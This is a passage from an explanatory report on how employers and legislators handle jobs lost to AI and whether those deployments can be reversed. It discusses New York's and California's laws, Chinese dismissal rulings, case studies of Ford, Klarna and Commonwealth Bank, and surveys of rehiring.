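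The ban on transferring existing duties protects the ability to revert better than any notice period, because people keep doing the work. It also makes the effects of AI harder to measure. To test an AI system on part of its caseload for a year, an agency would have to transfer existing duties to it, which the law appears to forbid even if every employee keeps a job. The limits expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators extend them. If agencies have run few trials by then, legislators will have little evidence about how AI would affect public jobs.

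The law's practical reach is uncertain. Its limits cover only AI systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affecting the public, and no court has interpreted its main terms. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law but cautions that many complaints stay private until they are decided.

### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Chinese courts have made some AI-related dismissals more expensive. In one case, a Beijing company switched to automated map data collection in 2024, abolished the department that had done it by hand, and dismissed a man who had worked there since 2009. The company relied on a rule that allows dismissal after a major change in the objective circumstances behind a contract. An arbitration panel and two courts rejected this argument, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They held that adopting AI was a foreseeable business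 choice and that the company couldn't pass the risk on to the employee. He was entitled to double the statutory severance pay.

A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case it published in April 2026. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a quality supervisor, surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay. The court found the dismissal unlawful, partly because a post with a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative.

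Both workers sought money, and neither ruling required the company to give the work back to people. Taylor Wessing points out that Chinese law still allows dismissal by mutual agreement, and redundancies after major technological innovation if the employer follows the proper procedure. Some reports made the rulings sound like a ban, including Fortune (2026), which wrote that companies can't dismiss employees just to replace them with AI.

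EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that China's State Council issued guidance in October 2026 asking employers to give advance notice and help with job transitions before large AI deployments. Notice before a deployment is more useful than notice before a layoff because the staff are still there.

### Delaying job loss and keeping the way back

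A rule can help workers a great deal without preserving an organisation's ability to revert. That ability depends on people still practising the work when the rule's delay ends.

| Rule or agreement | What it delays or prevents | Effect on the ability to revert |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 951 | Nothing beyond the existing 60 days | None |
| Chinese rulings | Dismissal without agreement or proper procedure | Little, since the AI keeps the work |
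| French consultation | Deployment, until the council gives its opinion | Preserves it until then |
| German co-determination | Deployment of software that can monitor staff, until both sides agree or a board decides | Depends on the terms the council obtains |
| US ports contract | Full automation until September 2030 | Keeps people in the work |
| New York's LOADinG Act | Transfer of existing public duties until July 2028 | Keeps people in the work but hinders trials |

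Sixty days' notice is far less than the eighteen months the claims office needs to measure its labor effects. The notice gives an adjuster time to look for another job, which is what notice laws are for. Higher severance can speed up the loss of capacity if it persuades experienced people to leave early, but it also makes each job cut more expensive, so some employers may wait until they are surer that the AI works.

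### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

Business groups opposed SB 951 mainly because of its cost and uncertainty. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce warned of compliance costs and penalties. The official analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) adds that the Chamber wanted legislators to wait for the review of layoff notices that Newsom had ordered in May. It also reports that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents technology companies, objected that employers would have more duties after an AI-related layoff than after an equally large one caused by a recession. The group called the bill's original test, that AI must be the whole cause, nearly impossible to apply. In more than 160 layoff notices in New York, no employer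 had blamed AI alone.

Unions replied that the state can't prepare for job losses it doesn't measure, and they pointed to about 55,000 layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. Legislators answered the objection about causation by extending the law to layoffs that AI caused "in substantial part". They addressed other complaints by moving the rules into the existing notice law and dropping the right to bid for jobs, which public employers said would conflict with civil service hiring. The employers' objection about unequal treatment has some merit, but the remaining duty adds only a few lines to a form they already have to file.

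In New York, the dispute is about the quality and cost of public services. The Manhattan Institute argues that AI is most useful for the routine work that the law prevents agencies from transferring to it, and that managers will avoid even permitted uses because nobody has defined "displacement". It cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by 14%. That study is weak evidence against this law, since the agents kept their duties and used AI to help with them.

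The Public Employees Federation, which represents state workers, called the law "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". New York State United Teachers (2025) argued that people should make the decisions that could change the lives of the public. This is a reason to keep people in charge of benefit claims or school placements, but it doesn't explain why an agency shouldn't automate data entry. A union local in Nassau County has been more flexible. It filed a complaint in 2025 after the district attorney's office automated case entry and union members lost overtime, and the local's president said that AI "should be negotiated".

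Negotiation could also resolve the law's conflict with measurement. When New York's limits come up for renewal in 2028, legislators could let an agency transfer duties to AI for a fixed trial period. The agency would have to keep the affected employees, have them practise the work, and return the duties to them on the end date unless the union agrees to continue.

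## Carrying out a reversal

When an insurer's board lets an AI deployment expire, or a trigger requires a reversal, the office has to return the work to people without leaving claims unpaid. The steps below are in the order the office would start them, though several overlap.

### From the decision to the last handover

The insurer first decides which claims people will take back, at what level of service, and by when. It also stops managers from cutting more jobs. Returning only some claims to people is cheaper, but those will often be the difficult ones, which people out of practice will struggle with most.

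The insurer keeps the AI running while adjusters return to the work. For a few weeks, they settle a sample of the same claims without seeing the AI's answers, and a supervisor investigates any differences. This can reveal a forgotten step, like the one the Finnish accountants left out for months after their software was gone. The insurer pays to have these claims processed twice, so the overlap needs an end date.

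Employers should start recalling former staff at once, because those people may need time to leave other jobs. Suppose 18 of the 37 people who left a 100-person department come back for a 20% raise on salaries of $100,000. Their raises cost $360,000 a year. The 63 who stayed will probably want the same raise, which would bring the total to $1.62 million a year.

Returning adjusters practise on closed claims, then on live ones that a colleague checks. If ten experienced adjusters spend half the week training colleagues who have only ever worked with AI, the office loses the output of five people when it is already short of staff.

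Meanwhile, the insurer has to restore its procedures and records. Management experts interviewed for *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts …* (Bussewitz, 2026) said that companies often document tasks such as bookkeeping poorly. The insurer has to update its manuals for every change in law and policy wording since the AI took over. It also has to mark the AI's notes in the claim files so that adjusters don't mistake the AI's inferences for something a customer said.

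The insurer then returns the work to adjusters in stages, perhaps a quarter of the claims at a time, and checks quality before each new stage. Suppose adjusters normally make mistakes in 5% of claims. If supervisors check 200 claims per stage and pause when they find 16 or more mistakes, they will pause needlessly about 4% of the time and catch a doubling of the error rate 86% of the time. In an office with 100 new claims a day, each stage gives adjusters another 25 a day, so it takes eight working days to collect 200. Four stages take more than six weeks. The insurer should keep its AI contract until the last check, in case a stage goes badly.

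Three companies are the standard examples of reversal, but none is known to have taken all these steps, and all three still use AI.

### Ford

Ford had relied on AI and automated checks to catch design and manufacturing faults. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to make a high-quality product. Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before anyone could build their knowledge into the automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

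In June 2026 Ford said it had taken on about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that some came from suppliers, and GoAuto writes that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" them. Fewer than 350 were therefore rehires, although headlines described the whole group that way. Ford has not published the number who returned after leaving.

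The veterans train junior staff, run mandatory weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that worked badly. Ford kept the AI, and one of its inspection systems, which uses smartphone cameras to check hose and electrical connections, now runs in 33 plants.

Ford has not said what the hiring cost. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, 350 of them cost $70 million a year. Recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so the hiring would pay for itself if it reduced that bill by 1.5%. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality within a year, but it also changed other parts of its quality control. Recall costs will take longer to show an effect because many recalls involve cars designed years ago.

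Ford's experience shows how long rebuilding expertise can take, even for a rich company that can hire from its suppliers. It also shows the advantage of those suppliers, which had kept people in practice while Ford was losing its own.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on an AI chatbot for customer service until its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in 2025 that the cost-cutting had gone too far. It then started recruiting human representatives again.

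The change was modest. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘AI rebounding’*) that Klarna had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for complex and sensitive cases. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since late 2022 and still credited AI for much of its improved efficiency. Over the same period, operating expenses had fallen 8% while revenue had doubled. The company has not published the cost of the new recruits, but it was too small to change those trends.

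Klarna's spokesperson described a new kind of customer service job. This is different from giving former employees their old jobs back, though according to some accounts Klarna rehired the staff it had replaced.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. A new AI voice bot was to replace 45 of them, all in customer service. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to answer.

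Staff reported the opposite. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal after the bank refused to share its call figures. In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts, apologised, and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The affected workers could keep their jobs, move to other ones, or leave with a payment.

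This was the fastest of the three reversals because the bank still had the staff and only had to cancel a plan, not recall or retrain anyone. The bank had also judged the bot's effect over too short a period. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

The bank went on using AI and cutting jobs. The union counts more than 1,000 job cuts in 2026, while the bank says over 500 of those affected moved into other roles, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Few of those cuts were in customer service, and the bank did not attribute all of them to AI.

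| Company | What people took back | Time | Cost | AI use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Design reviews and the correction of faulty AI tools | About three years | Not published | Continued, including cameras in 33 plants |
| Klarna | Complex and sensitive customer cases | Recruiting resumed in 2025; no end date given | Not published | Continued, with about half the headcount of 2022 |
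| Commonwealth Bank | 45 jobs that staff had not yet left | About a month | Not published; 45 salaries, plus payments to anyone who chose to leave | Continued |

### How the US Navy brought back celestial navigation

In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed teaching the skill in the 2015–16 academic year out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

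The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation after 17 years because the skill had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its graduates need it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam, so there were still people qualified to teach it. The government had also continued to publish the yearly tables of star positions that navigators use. If every insurer automated its claims work at the same time, there might be no comparable group of adjusters to learn from.

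The Naval Academy also brought back only short lessons, not the old course, and ships continued to navigate by satellite. Officers with a few lessons are far from able to navigate a fleet by the stars for months. The Navy restored a backup for emergencies, which is much easier than returning all of the work to people.

### What the surveys count

Reversals appear common in surveys. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports a February poll of 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. About 70% of those that rehired did so within six months.

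The Careerminds poll leaves out companies that automated without layoffs, for instance by not replacing people who left. It also could not detect slow reversals, because a company that cut jobs in the past year has not had time to refill them two years later. The short delays are therefore partly a result of which companies Careerminds asked.

Careerminds sells career services for laid-off workers and software for planning job cuts, and some of its headings overstate the answers. In one, it claims that 75% of organisations found AI layoffs cost more than they saved. In the figures below that heading, 31% said rehiring had cost more than the layoffs saved, 42% broke even and 27% saved money. In another, it claims that nine in ten would rethink their layoffs, but more than half of those would make only selective changes, such as cutting different roles.

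According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the talent-assessment company SHL instead commissioned an online survey of workers in June and July 2026. The 2,036 respondents were employed adults, about half in the US and half in the UK. Of the US respondents, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back, as did 13% of the UK respondents.

The headline of Hong's article describes this as "nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI", but the 19.1% is a share of all the American respondents, including those whom AI never replaced. The figure is implausible if taken literally. The US has roughly 160 million employed people, so about 30 million would have lost their jobs to AI and then been invited back. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 US job cuts that employers announced and attributed to AI from the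 start of 2025 through October 2026. Employers don't announce every cut or always give the true cause, but that can hardly explain a more than 170-fold difference. Some respondents may have counted a lost task or a changed shift as being replaced, or the online panel may not resemble the workforce.

SHL also surveyed only people with jobs. This left out anyone who lost work to AI and was still unemployed, so the survey can't show what share of replaced workers employers ask back. SHL has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tests that help companies assess staff before deciding whom to keep.

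*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester's finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Employers can express regret without rehiring anyone, and they may regret how managers made the cuts rather than the decision to automate. Forrester also forecasts that employers will reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports a forecast from Forrester's competitor Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees whom AI replaced. Gartner published its forecast alongside a planning method that it offers to employers.

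### Why personnel records show far fewer returns

Visier, which sells software for analysing personnel data, examined company records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations. Its *Layoff Boomerangs* finds that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* adds that the data run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months.

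| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | Companies with AI layoffs that refilled at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
| Forrester, in Stan | Employers that regret AI layoffs | 55% |
| Robert Half, in Hong | US hiring managers whose organisation cut positions because of AI and later reinstated the same or similar ones | 32% |
| SHL, in SmarterArticles | Employed Americans who say AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 19.1% |
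| Visier | Laid-off people whom the same company rehired, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |

Most of these results could be true at once. If a company cuts 100 jobs and later refills 40 of them, five with former employees and 35 with new recruits, Careerminds would count 40% of the roles as refilled, while Visier would count 5% of the people as rehired. Refilling those 40 jobs may be enough for an insurer to restore its service, but 95 of the original 100 workers would still have lost their jobs there.

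Surveys of companies also give small and large employers equal weight. Suppose one company refills five of ten lost jobs and another refills none of 1,000. Half of the companies have refilled half of their lost jobs, but fewer than 1% of all the lost jobs have come back.

Visier's rate is also not specific to AI, since it includes layoffs during recessions and mergers, and most of its data come from before companies cut many jobs because of AI. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), and Visier's researcher said it was hard to tell why. A later study of AI layoffs alone might find a higher rate. But the 5.3% is based on what companies did, so it is the best available starting point for an employer estimating how many former staff would come back without a recall agreement.

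It still doesn't give the share of people who would accept an invitation, because most laid-off workers never receive one. The earlier capacity calculation assumed that half would accept. In SHL's survey, only 8% of replaced workers said they would refuse whatever the circumstances, but the other 92% had conditions that an employer might not meet.

### What returning workers want, and what they get

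According to SHL, 51% of these workers would want a substantial raise before they returned, 42% would want written guarantees of job security, and 40% would want full information about how the company would use AI in their role. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggested to Bussewitz that returning workers ask for a renewable one-year contract with a payment if the employer ends it early.

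An insurer could agree to most of this before anyone leaves. A right of recall at a stated wage costs little if the insurer never uses it, and it saves the insurer from having to bargain with people who know that claims are piling up. A job security guarantee is a bigger commitment, because it limits what the insurer can do if a better AI system becomes available a year later.

The raises have been small. Visier found that returning employees received 5% more on average, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. On a salary of $100,000, the difference is $3,000 a year, much less than an employer would typically spend on severance and rehiring. Returners were disproportionately managers and high performers, who could probably bargain better than most.

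Visier's raises went to people who returned to the same company, whereas Forrester expects many jobs to return offshore or at much lower wages. According to Stan's headline, employers pay returning people less, but Forrester's forecast is about jobs, which other people may fill. Both findings can be true, because an employer could give a few experienced employees a raise and send the remaining jobs abroad.

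There is little direct evidence of how often work moves abroad after an AI layoff. Information Age reported in 2025 that Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India a few months after dismissing hundreds of Australian workers. The union accused the bank of doing the same in 2026, and the bank denied it. These cases illustrate how an employer could restore its capacity without bringing back any of the lost jobs, though neither shows that AI had first taken over the work.

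### Do reversals show that automation is easy to undo?

On an optimistic reading, these cases suggest that employers don't need to pay to keep AI deployments reversible. Commonwealth Bank changed course in a month, and most of the companies in the Careerminds poll that rehired did so within six months. Many more reversals may also happen than the press reports, because companies that have told shareholders about savings from AI have reason to rehire quietly, as SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz.

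But an employer that has lost its experts, procedures and old software can't return the work to people within six months by rehiring, so it doesn't appear among the companies that did. Suppose 100 employers want to return work to people, but only 40 can do so within six months and the rest can't at all. A survey of those that succeeded would find that reversal takes less than six months, even though most of the employers that wanted to reverse couldn't. None of the surveys above reports how many employers tried to go back and failed. They would have counted Canada's government, which found no workable way back from Phoenix, as an employer that never reversed.

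An employer may keep its AI because it works, even if it could reverse the deployment. In the Careerminds poll, 21% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems. But 33% said they had lost critical skills when they laid people off, and 28% said their remaining staff couldn't fill the gap. The poll doesn't show how many of those employers had wanted to reverse.

Some apparent reversals may not have involved automation. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 350 executives at large companies and found that companies with good returns from AI had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with poor returns. A company that blames AI for cost-saving cuts and hires again when business improves has reversed a layoff, but people may have been doing the work throughout. In the Robert Half survey, 39% of the managers who reinstated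 roles gave increased business demand as a reason.

The selection argument is the stronger of the two for an employer planning a full deployment. The quick reversals mostly involve recent cuts, and the well-documented ones returned only part of the work to people. Ford, which needed deep expertise, took about three years even though it could recruit from its suppliers. These cases are good evidence that an employer can correct an early mistake while it still has experienced people or can hire them, but they provide almost no evidence about a company that has run a whole operation on AI for five years.

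The companies reversed course because AI had failed to do the work well enough, or because they had misjudged how much work there was. None did so because a system that worked well had reduced junior hiring or eroded workers' skills, so these cases don't show that an employer would reverse a deployment for its workers' sake.
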